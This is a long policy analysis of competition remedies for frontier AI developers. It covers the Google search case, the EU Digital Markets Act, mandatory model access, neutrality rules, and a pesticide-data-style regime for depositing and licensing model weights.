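Google appealed the whole ruling on 16 January 2026. The government appealed in February, seeking the ban on payments but no longer the sale of Chrome. In a brief supporting Google, summarised in *United States v. Google LLC* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects that the order makes Google deal with rivals without evidence that this would cure any specific violation, and that it reaches AI markets no court has judged. The appeals court had not scheduled argument by 21 October. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision is therefore likely in 2027, and it could remove AI companies from the remedy or end the data sharing altogether.

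The judgment took effect in February 2026, but data sharing did not begin then. Google asked Mehta to suspend the sharing requirement during the appeal. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that he refused in May because access was still months away and Google couldn't yet show any harm. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension.

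Setting up the committee has taken much of the time. The court appointed the first three members on 21 January, according to a status report from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). By May the parties were arguing over whether Google's outside lawyers could read applicants' business plans, according to a later status report (2026). A start-up might well hesitate to apply if Google's lawyers could read its plans. In August the parties were still negotiating who would protect the committee's members and staff against legal claims, according to that month's report (2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has also complained to the court that the enforcers' proposals go beyond the order.

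### Set against the pace of AI

Because of the notice rule, no competitor could have received anything before late June 2026, 68 months after the complaint. It took about 45 of those months to prove the violation, 13 to choose the remedy and three to settle its wording. The AT&T and Microsoft cases were similarly slow. The government sued Microsoft in May 1998, the final decree came in November 2002, and appeals lasted until 2004.

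AI developers can catch up with each other in much less time than this case has taken. OpenAI previewed o1, and DeepSeek answered it, after Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law and before the remedies hearing began in April 2025. At the older of METR's two rates, the length of task that models can complete doubles nearly ten times in 68 months. Skipping the trial wouldn't solve the problem, because the stages after it took more than 22 months, enough for six doublings at the newer rate.

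A lawsuit can change behaviour before any remedy starts, as Bell's early licensing of the transistor showed. Mehta noted that his first ruling was already influencing Google's contracts, including one with Samsung for Gemini. The *Amicus Brief* (2026) from the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, argues however that Google used the two years after that ruling to capture the new AI markets. "Capture" seems too strong while OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead of Google on capability. But Google could still win the contest over which assistant comes with a phone, and a two-year delay helps it do so.

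Some of this delay occurs only once. After the licences and security rules are in place, Google has 30 days to give index data to each newly certified competitor.

### Europe's attempt to skip the trial

The European Union's Digital Markets Act places duties on the largest platforms whether or not they have broken competition law. Since March 2024, Google has had to give rival search engines anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It must also let other companies use the same Android features that its own services use, free of charge.

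The Act left Google to work out the details first. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* argues that Google used this discretion to undermine the data sharing, and that the American order is better because it puts the plaintiffs and the committee in charge. DuckDuckGo complained that Google's anonymization method removed about 99% of queries, including the rare ones DuckDuckGo most wanted.

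On 27 January 2026 the European Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do. One covers search data, including how it is anonymised and whether AI chatbot providers are entitled to it. The other covers the Android features that Gemini uses and that rival AI providers want on equal terms. Under the Commission's six-month timetable, binding measures were due in late July 2026, nearly 29 months after the duties began. That is less than half as long as the American case took, but still long enough for four doublings even at METR's older rate.

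The Android proceeding deals with other assistants' access to Android's features, which the American order doesn't cover. Mehta barred Google from making phone makers install Gemini to get Google Maps, but he didn't make it open those features to rivals. An assistant that can't respond to a spoken command or act inside other apps may lose to a weaker one that can. Equal access to the phone would help a rival that already has a good model, but a rival with a worse model would still have to improve it without Google's help.

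## Mandatory access to models that stay on the developer's servers

Neither the American search order nor the Digital Markets Act makes Google share its AI models. A further remedy would make a dominant developer sell access to its models to everyone on fair terms, including its competitors. The developer would keep the weights on its own servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already sell this kind of access, but they choose their customers and set the terms.

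### Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost falls as the developer adds customers. One model can serve many industries with small adjustments, and the companies that move first secure chips, data and experienced staff before others can. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, where these resources are easier to get.

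OpenAI was clearly ahead when Vipra and Korinek wrote. Since then Anthropic has caught up with it on capability, and Google is close behind. The price of OpenAI's best model fell during 2025 from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. But the market is still concentrated. Three companies dominate the supply of models to other businesses, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026), and payments for access passed $37 billion in 2025, triple the year before. This is far from a monopoly, but it doesn't refute Vipra and Korinek, who had allowed for "a small number of" leading producers.

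Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that the theory itself is wrong, because a fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large compared with the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it for customers and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, one firm could serve OpenAI's customers for $6 billion, while two firms sharing them would spend $7 billion in total. One firm is cheaper, which meets the definition of a natural monopoly, but two would spend only 17% more, and the revenue would cover both firms' costs.

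They also stress that others can follow cheaply. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Less than two years later, DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. The cost of reaching a given level of capability halves about every eight months.

The argument is weakest in what it counts as a fixed cost. Both DeepSeek's figure and the $1 billion leave out the research done before the training run. If staying at the frontier also takes, say, $10 billion of research a year, one firm would spend $16 billion and two would spend $27 billion, which looks much more like a natural monopoly. The argument also relies on followers staying about six months behind, and a six-month lead is worth more as progress speeds up. Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that if models learned to improve themselves, the incumbents that invested most would gain lasting advantages.

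The market could become a natural monopoly, but it isn't one now. The more immediate reason for an access rule is that the few suppliers compete with their own customers. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to companies that make coding tools and also sells its own coding tool.

### When the law already requires access

American courts have sometimes made a monopolist share a facility that competitors can't do without. In 1912 the Supreme Court dealt with a group of railway companies that had bought up every crossing over the Mississippi at St. Louis. It ordered them to admit other railways on fair terms and did not break the group up. Guggenberger (2021), in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*, traces how lower courts turned this idea into the essential-facilities doctrine. The usual version comes from a 1983 case that the telephone company MCI brought against AT&T,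 and it has four elements:

- a monopolist controls the facility
- a competitor can't reasonably duplicate it
- the monopolist denies the competitor access
- providing access is feasible.

A company that Anthropic turns away today would probably fail on the first two, since it can go to OpenAI or Google.

An antitrust claim for access would also have to overcome the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon to let rivals use its local telephone network, and rivals complained that many of their orders were going unfilled. A customer of one rival then sued under antitrust law, alleging that Verizon served its own customers first. The Court rejected the claim, saying it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine and did not need to decide whether to do so. It reasoned that forced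 sharing can discourage investment by the monopolist, the rival or both, and that it makes courts act as "central planners" who set prices and terms.

The Court left a narrow exception, based on a 1985 case from Aspen, Colorado. The owner of three ski mountains had ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and then refused to sell its tickets to that competitor even at full retail price. Giving up profitable business suggested that the company was willing to lose money to hurt a rival. It had also refused to supply something it already sold to the public, whereas Verizon's network components existed "only deep within the bowels of Verizon" until Congress required the company to share them.

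A model sold to the public is much more like a lift ticket, so a developer with monopoly power might well lose such a case if it sold to everyone except one competitor. An American court would be very unlikely to order access to a model that the developer uses only for its own research, because that model is more like Verizon's network components.

European law has moved towards mandatory access, but its limits are similar. Under the Bronner judgment of 1998, as summarised by LexBlog, a dominant company breaks the law by refusing access only if the facility is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition in a related market, and the company has no objective justification. Later judgments narrowed when this test applies, and since the Slovak Telekom ruling of 2021 it hasn't applied to a company that supplies its competitors, but does so badly. The Kluwer Competition Law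 Blog's *How indispensable is the indispensability criterion in cases of refusal to supply* (2021) gives the examples of late delivery, unfair terms, and supplying everything but the "magic dust".

A 2025 judgment on Android Auto, Google's software for car displays, went further by addressing an outright refusal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a dominant company may abuse its position by refusing to make its platform work with another company's app if the platform would have made the app more attractive. The company can defend itself by showing that access would compromise the platform's security or integrity. This looser rule covers platforms that the owner has opened to other companies. In December 2025, in a case about the oil company Lukoil's fuel depots and pipelines, the same court kept the strict test for facilities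 that a company developed or bought for its own business.

A hosted model that thousands of companies build on resembles Android Auto, while a model that only the developer's researchers use resembles the pipeline. So both legal systems most strongly protect the models that a leader never releases. Both also require proof of monopoly power or dominance, which is hard to show while three strong suppliers compete.

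### A strict test or a neutrality rule

Zapata Sevilla (2024), in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, wants Europe to keep access orders rare. Part of the reward for building a good model is the chance to enter new markets with it, and a developer that has to share that chance will invest less. A common reply is that big technology companies have already earned enough from their monopolies to pay for the research. Zapata Sevilla points to expensive failures such as Windows Phone and Google Plus, which those profits also had to cover. (The reply is weaker still for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no old monopoly to live on.)

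He also opposes a special access law. Lawmakers opened up telecommunications with access rules that were supposed to give way to competition, but after more than twenty years the rules were still expanding. A statutory duty would also make access claims easier to win in court, because a company that already has a legal duty to give access can't insist on the Bronner test.

Zapata Sevilla accepts that indispensability may be too strict a requirement for digital markets, where nothing physically prevents a rival from building an alternative. He would relax it and ask why the company refused. The refusal would be illegal only if its sole plausible purpose was to exclude competitors, as shown by objective evidence such as giving up short-term profit. Under this test, the Aspen ski company's refusal would be illegal.

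Few AI developers would. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a maker of coding software, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. Anthropic gave up revenue, as the ski company had. But it could say it did not want to help OpenAI study its product, and any provider short of chips can say it would rather serve customers who will stay. A court would need months of documents and testimony to decide whether such reasons were genuine, and under a sole-purpose test one genuine reason is enough.

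Ramzanali and Wheeler use the same episode to argue for the opposite approach. They want Congress or the states to bar model providers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality of service, as lawmakers once did with railways and telephone companies. A provider could not cut off a customer for competing with it elsewhere, slow rival applications while favouring its own, or use customers' data to copy those customers' products. Nine in ten companies in a recent class at the start-up incubator Y Combinator were built around AI, and nearly all of them depended on the three big providers.

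This would be much quicker to enforce than antitrust law, because nobody would have to define a market or prove that a model is indispensable. Windsurf could have complained the same day. It would also discourage investment less than compulsory licensing, since the developer keeps its weights and sets its own prices. But it needs new legislation. The European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI, and in the United States the rule is still a proposal.

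Much would depend on what counts as "unjust". A provider has good reasons to treat some customers differently, such as large orders, limited capacity or signs that a customer is looking for ways to attack a power grid. Hosted access spreads dangerous capabilities less than any other diffusion remedy, but only because the provider can end it at once. A neutrality rule should therefore let the provider cut a customer off immediately and then justify the decision within a short deadline, with a penalty if the safety reason was a pretext.

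### How a provider can comply on paper

A provider that has to serve its competitors can still serve them badly. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) lists ways to do this without changing the posted price. The provider can move competitors' requests back in the queue, reject more of them at busy times, limit how much text the model will read at once, or keep the newest version for its own products. If the model chooses which tools and services to use, the provider can have it choose the provider's own. Outsiders can hardly detect most of this, and each difference has a plausible innocent explanation, such as limited capacity or abuse prevention.

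Small delays add up when software calls a model many times in a row. If a coding agent makes 200 consecutive calls, the job takes just under 17 minutes at five seconds per call and 19 minutes at 5.7 seconds. The slowest responses matter too, because about 87% of such jobs will include at least one call from the slowest 1%.

Besanson and Celani propose an audit that compares the service a provider gives its own applications with the service it gives similar outside customers in the same region, on the same tier and under the same load. The audit would flag a difference of more than about 15% in the slowest response times, or in the share of requests refused, if the difference lasted over a rolling seven-day window and the provider had no documented reason for it. Some differences are legitimate, since an application that runs in the same building as the model will be faster. The auditor would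 need data from inside the company to distinguish these from deliberate slowing. A provider that knew the threshold could also slow its competitors by 14% indefinitely without being flagged, as happens to the coding agent described above.

Equal prices can also be misleading. A provider might charge everyone, including its own applications division, $8 for the model use that a typical coding job needs, and then sell finished jobs to the public for $7. The division's loss is only a transfer within the company, but an equally efficient independent firm loses at least $1 on every job. European law treats this as a separate abuse called a margin squeeze. Wolters Kluwer's *Android Auto* notes that the victim doesn't have to prove that the input was indispensable.

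Quality is harder to audit than speed or price. A regulator could run a fixed set of tasks through the public service and through the provider's own product, and would often find that the product did better. The provider might have given outsiders a weaker model, or it might have trained the model to work with its own product's tools, which is ordinary good engineering. A rule against such training would effectively ban integrated products.

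The same kind of complaint against Verizon suggests that a regulator, rather than a court, should enforce a neutrality rule. Verizon's rivals went to two telephone regulators in late 1999. New York's regulator issued its first order in February 2000, and together the two imposed $13 million in payments and required daily and weekly performance reports. Both had ended their extra supervision by that summer. The antitrust suit over the same conduct lasted until 2004 and achieved nothing. An AI regulator with its own engineers and standing access to the providers' logs could probably act as quickly as the telephone regulators did, while a court probably could not.

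### Whether market power helps innovation

Goldstein and Salib doubt that governments should do anything yet, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on how innovation drives growth. They read this work as showing that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to keep them working but can still profit from success. AI may be close to that point. If the few frontier developers can earn high profits for some months before cheaper followers compete them away, each advance is rewarded and the leaders then have to innovate again. (For now these companies run at a significant loss, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mostly to heavy spending on research and growth.) Nobody knows which research direction will work, so it is better for several companies to make large bets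 than for a regulator to pick a direction.

The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the Verizon case, saying that the chance to charge monopoly prices, "at least for a short period", is what attracts risk-takers. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024), a law journal article, criticises the Court for turning this idea into a reason to defer to monopolists.

This is a strong argument against treating AI developers as public utilities, with one approved supplier and regulated prices, which is the policy Goldstein and Salib mainly attack. It is much weaker against a ban on discrimination, which leaves several suppliers in place and lets them charge what they like. Goldstein and Salib also set aside vertical integration, where one company works at several levels of an industry, to keep the analysis simple, but this is what Ramzanali and Wheeler are worried about.

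Frontier developers' customers also innovate. After the AT&T decree, young, small firms and individual inventors increased their use of Bell's patents far more than other companies did. A start-up that expects its supplier to copy its product or cut off its access has less reason to build anything, and the frontier developers' research budgets don't reflect that loss.

The argument also assumes that the profits are temporary. If a leader uses its models to pull away, followers can no longer compete its profits away, and it can slow down or raise prices. By Goldstein and Salib's reasoning, the market would then have too little competition, and more would increase innovation. They qualify their claim with "at least for now", which is reasonable while three companies are close together at the top. A government that waits for clear proof that one has pulled away may act too late, since the best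 evidence is inside the company.

### Using a model and building a rival to it

Most of these rules protect companies that build products on top of a model. The Bronner test concerns competition in a related market, and Ramzanali and Wheeler would protect a customer that competes "in other areas". A rival developer such as DeepSeek or Mistral wants to compete in the market for models itself, and whether access helps it do so depends partly on what the contract allows.

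A developer could use a rival's model in three ways. It could build the model into a product, as any other customer does. It could use the model to write code, design experiments and find bugs in its own AI research. Or it could train its own model on the rival model's output. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models this way, though the ban is hard to enforce. An access rule that left such terms in place would let a developer sell products built on a rival's model, but would do little to help it replace that model with its own.

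Mandatory access could even make the market less contestable. A company that can rent the best model on guaranteed terms has less reason to spend billions developing its own, an effect on rivals that the Supreme Court warned about. Customers would have many sellers to choose from, but those sellers might all be offering the same model. Vipra and Korinek point out that an error in such a model would spread to everything built on it, and that the provider's ability to withdraw access would give it enormous power.

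Lawmakers could override contract terms that ban rivals from training on the leader's answers. A follower could then copy much of a new model's ability for a fraction of the cost, and the leader would lose a large part of its return. A milder rule would keep the ban but guarantee that rival developers can buy the model as a research assistant at the ordinary price, so the leader would be paid for their use. This milder rule is the form of mandatory access most likely to shorten a lead, because it gives the follower the same AI research assistance as the leader.

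### Models kept for internal research

Even that version works only if the leader sells access to the model it uses itself, but developers use new models internally before they release them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that is clear only when unreleased models are counted, which suggests that the gap between internal use and release still matters.

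Suppose again that two developers have equal compute and one is six months behind, but that each one's research speed depends on the best model it can use, whether its own or rented. The leader is gaining one unit of capability a month when it starts selling the follower access to each model two months after its own researchers get it. From then on, the follower progresses as fast as the leader did two months earlier. If the leader's pace rises to four units a month and holds there, the lead shrinks to three months, whereas without access it would have stayed at six. If the leader accelerates further, the lead approaches two months but never falls below that.

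Mandatory access therefore cannot shrink the lead below the delay before release. If the leader holds its models back for six months, access does not help this follower, whose own model is already as good as any it can buy. Even perfectly fair terms of sale would not change the lead.

Mandatory access might also lengthen the delay, because a developer that must offer every released model to its competitors on equal terms has a new reason to release late, or to release a weaker version and keep the full one. None of the neutrality duties would prevent either practice. Besanson and Celani's audit compares outside customers with the provider's own applications, so it would miss a model used only for research inside the company.

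A law could close this gap by applying from a model's first internal use. For example, a leader might have to offer rivals any model within 60 days of its own researchers starting to rely on it. The regulator would need to know which models exist, which METR's reviewers could not establish for themselves at Anthropic. It would also have to set a price for something that has never been on sale, the task for which the Supreme Court thought courts were unsuited. Safety testing may take longer than 60 days, in which case the leader would have to give outsiders access to a half-tested model or stop using it. Stopping may be better, since a model too dangerous for a monitored competitor may also be too dangerous to put in charge of AI research.

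The rule would also have to set how much rivals can use the model, because their use takes chips away from the leader's own research. Otherwise, a leader could offer its newest model on the required day, at a fair price and full speed, but set aside only 2% of its chips for rivals. Its own researchers could then use the model up to 49 times as much as all its rivals combined.

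## Ten years' exclusivity, then a licence: the US pesticide-data rule as a template

A rival that rents the leading developer's model depends on that developer's chips. With its own copy of the weights, the rival could use its own chips, but the developer would lose far more. Lawmakers could reduce this loss by giving the developer exclusive use of the model for a fixed time before it must share the weights. Patents work this way, and so does a US law on pesticide test data, which is the closer precedent because it covers trade secrets.

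### Why the patent bargain misses frontier models

A patent owner gets exclusive rights in exchange for publishing an invention. Those rights usually end 20 years after the application, and anyone can then follow the published description.

AI developers can mostly avoid this exchange, and Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a law blog post, explains why they would want to. Weights, training data and algorithms are easy to keep secret, while a patent application can become public after 18 months. Examiners may also reject an algorithm as an abstract idea, and a developer would struggle to detect a rival's use of its patented training method. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) argues that copyright fits no better, because weights are functional rather than expressive. Developers instead rely on secrecy and on contracts that restrict what customers may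 do with a model.

Information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Model weights very probably qualify. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that much else may too, such as research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that a company has reached a certain capability. The owner never has to publish any of this, and the protection has no end date.

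A trade secret, unlike a patent, gives no protection against a rival that works out the same thing independently. If rivals normally catch up within six months, a law that ended exclusivity after a year would rarely matter. It would matter when rivals had stopped catching up, which is the situation diffusion remedies are meant to address.

### How the pesticide rule works

No one may sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it, and the applicant has to supply test results. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data by the early 1980s. Without access to such data, another company that wanted to sell the same chemical would have had to repeat the tests at similar cost, even though the EPA already had the results.

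Congress tried to fix this in 1972 by amending the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) to let later applicants rely on earlier data if they paid for it. But it exempted trade secrets, and the chemical companies persuaded several courts that the exemption covered most of their test data. In 1978 Congress replaced the exemption with a time limit.

The current text of the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* keeps data supporting a new active ingredient exclusive for ten years after the EPA registers the product. The EPA may then use the data to assess a rival's product, but the rival must offer to pay if fewer than 15 years have passed since the data were submitted. If a company submitted its tests in 2010 and the EPA registered the product in 2012, rivals needed permission to rely on the tests until 2022, had to offer payment from then until 2025, and could rely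 on them for free after that.

The two companies negotiate the fee. If they haven't agreed after 90 days, either can demand binding arbitration, which courts can review only for fraud or similar misconduct. An owner that refuses to take part loses its right to be paid, and a rival that refuses loses its registration. The EPA doesn't wait for the fee to be settled before registering the rival's product. According to its *Pesticide Registration Manual*, the agency also stays out of fee disputes, so it doesn't have to work out what the data are worth.

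The rival cites the tests and the EPA consults its own files, so the rival doesn't receive the data through this procedure. It still has to know how to make the chemical. A literal copy of the rule would let an AI developer cite the leader's safety tests, which would be nearly useless because tests of one model show little about another. The parts worth copying are the timetable and the way of settling the fee.

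### When forced sharing is a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Monsanto argued that FIFRA did this to its data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under this clause. It added that a company loses that property when others may use the secret, even if the company can still use it, because the secret's value lies in keeping it from competitors.

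Whether the government had taken anything depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data:

- **Before 22 October 1972**, no law promised to keep the data exclusive, so there was no taking.
- **From then until 30 September 1978**, the law promised confidentiality for trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking, unless arbitration paid Monsanto enough.
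- **From 1 October 1978**, Monsanto knew that exclusivity would end after ten years and chose to apply anyway, so there was no taking.

Advance notice therefore decided the constitutional question for all new data. Two other parts of the ruling would help a diffusion remedy. The Court held that making a market more competitive is a public purpose, rejecting Monsanto's objection that the law took its property to benefit its competitors. It also held that Monsanto couldn't get an injunction against the sharing. The company had to go through arbitration first and could then sue the government for any shortfall.

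Congress can't always avoid paying for what it takes by announcing its plans in advance, though. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw) concerned a rule that made raisin growers give the government part of their crop, 47% in one year. The government argued that the growers had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Supreme Court disagreed, writing that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack" (quoted in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *The right to use your property isn't a privilege*). It limited *Monsanto* to special benefits such as a permit to sell hazardous chemicals.

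A compulsory deposit can fail for the same reason. In the D.C. Circuit's *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Garland* (2023), a small publisher challenged a demand for free copies of its books for the Library of Congress. Publishers once had to deposit books to get or keep their copyright. Copyright is now automatic, so the publisher received nothing in return, and the appeals court held that the demand was a taking. It didn't decide whether a demand for electronic copies would also be a taking, which is the question a deposit of model weights would raise.

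### Whether a model is more like a pesticide or a raisin

A model that can break into computer networks has more in common with a pesticide. Congress could probably require a licence to sell such a model and make later sharing a condition of the licence. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) draws a similar lesson from *Monsanto* for laws that make AI companies disclose information. But he notes that scholars disagree about how far it goes, since some think the government may not make a company give up property rights to get a licence.

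The argument is weaker for a model that the developer uses only in its own research, because a company running its own software on its own computers isn't asking for permission to sell anything. In *Horne* the Court repeated its earlier view that building on one's own land isn't a government benefit, even where it requires a permit. Congress might still regulate dangerous internal use, but it should expect to pay for any weights it makes the company hand over. This is a problem for the remedy because a runaway lead would probably depend on unreleased models.

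Existing models raise another problem, because their developers had no notice that they might have to share. No law promised them secrecy as the 1972 law did Monsanto, but a company may not need an explicit promise. Hattingh describes a 2002 case in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients. The court found that tobacco companies could expect secrecy because American law had traditionally allowed it. Hattingh worries that new state AI laws will create the same expectation, because they let developers black out trade secrets in their safety documents. Lawmakers who might want a sharing rule in 2030 would do well to announce it now, even if they leave the details for later.

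Courts have hardly begun to apply any of this to AI. Elon Musk's xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. According to Musser, a federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law because xAI hadn't shown that the law threatened any trade secret, and xAI appealed. The judge's reason wouldn't apply to an order to hand over model weights, because such an order would plainly threaten a trade secret.

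### Deposit under seal, then a licence

The following design is an illustration adapted from FIFRA, with invented deadlines:

1. A developer registers each new frontier model within 30 days of its researchers starting to rely on it, or on release if that comes first. It deposits an encrypted copy with a custodian, and a separate body holds the key.
2. For a fixed term, nobody may open the deposit without the developer's permission.
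3. When the term ends, a rival that meets security standards can apply for a copy. It pays a provisional fee and receives the model without waiting for the final price.
4. If the two companies can't agree on a price within 90 days, an arbitrator sets it.

The provisional fee is needed because FIFRA's penalty wouldn't work here. The EPA can cancel the registration of a company that refuses to pay, and the company then has to stop selling. But an AI developer that lost its licence might secretly keep the weights.

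Some of these elements appear in published proposals, but for other purposes. Musser recommends arbitration and licence conditions for transparency rules. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, would require developers to release small "analog" versions of their frontier models, with a pilot stage before the requirement became binding. It compares this to patents, which make drug companies disclose their inventions but protect their commercial lead. The small models would deliberately lack the full model's abilities, to limit misuse and keep them from replacing the commercial product. They could therefore help safety researchers a good deal without helping a rival displace the leader.

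The deposit has to contain much more than a small model to help a rival. The weights are useless without the code that runs them, and an AI agent may also depend on software that lets it use tools and keep track of long tasks. With these, a rival could run and adapt the model. To build a better one, it would also need the training code, the method for selecting and mixing the data, and the records of experiments, including failed ones. The training data are harder to include, because other people own rights in much of them and the developer may not be allowed to pass them on.

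Depositing the methods early has an advantage over ordering the developer to explain them years later, because the researchers who did the work are still there and the company needs good records for its own use. An inspector could check a recipe by training a small model with it and comparing the result with the developer's small-scale runs. This wouldn't catch every omission, since some techniques matter only at large scale.

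The custodian would be a major target for thieves, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes and fits on one hard drive. A safer option is to deposit only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. The developer would keep the weights, and when the term ended, an inspector could use the hash to check whether it was handing over the registered file. But the developer could then refuse to hand the file over, or claim to have lost it. With either method, an inspector would also have to check that the registered file was the model actually in use, for example by comparing its answers with those of the running system.

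Licensing would spread dangerous capabilities more than hosted access does, but the rule could at least limit who qualifies. FIFRA has a precedent in a separate provision that makes safety data available to the public: the EPA may not give those data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the owner consents. (Releasing weights to everyone when the term ends would remove even this control.)

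The starting date of the exclusivity period matters as much as its length. As with mandatory access, a rule that starts the period at release would miss models kept for internal research. Starting it at first internal use would cover them, but the takings problem is worst and enforcement is hardest at that point. Pesticide registration needs little policing because an unregistered product is easy to spot on a shop shelf, whereas an unregistered model in a data centre is harder to detect.

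Congress could instead make the deposit voluntary and offer something new in return, as copyright law once did. For instance, developers that deposited a model could get a temporary right to stop anyone from training on its answers, which they now mostly try to prevent by contract. This would be much safer constitutionally. Developers worried about imitators might well accept, but a developer that was extending its lead and keeping its best model to itself would have little reason to.

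### Choosing the length of the term

FIFRA's ten years of exclusivity suit the pesticide industry, where a new product can take 14 to 22 years to develop, as the trial court in Monsanto's case found. In AI, ten years would be almost the same as permanent exclusivity, because even at the older of METR's two rates, the length of task that models can complete would double 17 times in that time.

The economist William Nordhaus analysed how long a patent should last in 1969. A longer term promises inventors more money, so they invent more. But it also makes everyone wait longer for cheap access to inventions that a shorter term would have been enough to produce. For AI models, let *n(T)* be the number that developers build if the term is *T* months. An extra month brings *n′(T)* additional models, each with a net benefit *B* to society. It also delays access to the other *n(T)* models, at a loss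 of *L* each. Lawmakers should lengthen the term until the two effects balance:

*n′(T)* × *B* = *n(T)* × *L*

The best exclusivity term is limited because each extra month adds less incentive than the one before. A model earns little in its third year, so the prospect of that year's profits persuades few developers to start a project. If only one project is possible, the best term is the shortest one that lets the developer recover the project's cost, because a longer term delays access for no benefit.

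For AI, the loss *L* from a month's delay is hard to estimate. It may be very large if the leader is using the model to pull away from its rivals. If the model would help criminals more than it helps honest users, the delay is a benefit and *L* is negative.

### A worked example

An invented model costs $1 billion to develop. In its first month it earns a margin (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) of $150 million, and each month's margin is 10% lower than the last. When the term ends, rivals get the model for free and competition cuts the margin to zero. Ignoring interest, the developer's total earnings after *n* months, in millions of dollars, are:

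150 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 = 1,500 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

This comes to $977 million after 10 months and $1,029 million after 11, so the term must be at least 11 months to repay the cost. Even with permanent exclusivity, the developer would earn no more than $1.5 billion.

Failed projects lengthen the term, because revenue from the successful ones has to cover their cost. The average pesticide company tested 20,000 chemicals for every one it sold, though it presumably dropped most of them before spending much on them. If one AI project in four fails after the developer has spent the full $1 billion on it, the three that succeed must earn back $4 billion. That is $1.33 billion each, which takes 21 months.

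Faster obsolescence has a similar effect. If the margin falls by 14% a month instead of 10%, the developer needs 18 months to earn back its $1 billion.

| Change to the example | Shortest term that repays the cost |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| One project in four fails, at half the full cost | 15 months |
| One project in four fails, at full cost | 21 months |
| One project in three fails, at full cost | No term is long enough |
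| Margin falls 14% a month, no failures | 18 months |
| Margin falls 15% a month or more, no failures | No term is long enough |

A fall of 15% a month is not extreme for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. The slowest rate is about 17% a month. Margins need not fall as fast as prices, since serving a model also gets cheaper and customers use more of it. But a term that looks generous when lawmakers set it could be too short a year later.

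Faster progress therefore creates a conflict, because keeping the leader close to its rivals requires a shorter term, while letting it recover its costs requires a longer one. If capability doubled every two months, a rival whose best model is the licensed one would be behind by a factor of 45 with the 11-month term and 512 with the 18-month term.

The example leaves out two things that make the conflict less severe. Customers who leave a model often move to the same developer's next model, so the company keeps those earnings, and the developer also benefits from using the model in its research. But the term may start before sales do. If a developer used a model internally for seven months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a term that ran from first internal use would have to last 18 months to allow 11 months of sales.

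### What the licence fee can do

Licence fees allow a shorter period of exclusivity. In the original example, six months of exclusivity would earn the developer $703 million, and three licensees paying $99 million each would make up the rest of the $1 billion.

But the developer would also lose $797 million in later earnings, and it could ask the arbitrator to charge the licensees for all of it, at $266 million each. *Monsanto* supports this measure of compensation where there has been a taking, because the Court spoke of compensating the company for the lost market value of its data. Together, the licensees would then pay as much as the model would have earned one exclusive seller, but they would earn less from it because they would be competing with each other. They would agree only if the model was also worth a lot to their own research, or if the government paid part of the fee.

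The standard for setting the fee could therefore matter more than the length of the term, but FIFRA doesn't provide a standard. The trial court in Monsanto's case complained that the law gave arbitrators no guidance, and the Supreme Court left the issue for later. An AI law could state that fees should cover a developer's costs, including a fair share of its spending on failures, but not all the profit it might have made. For models built after the law passed and sold under a licence, that lower standard would probably survive a takings challenge, because the developer would have known the terms before it spent the money.

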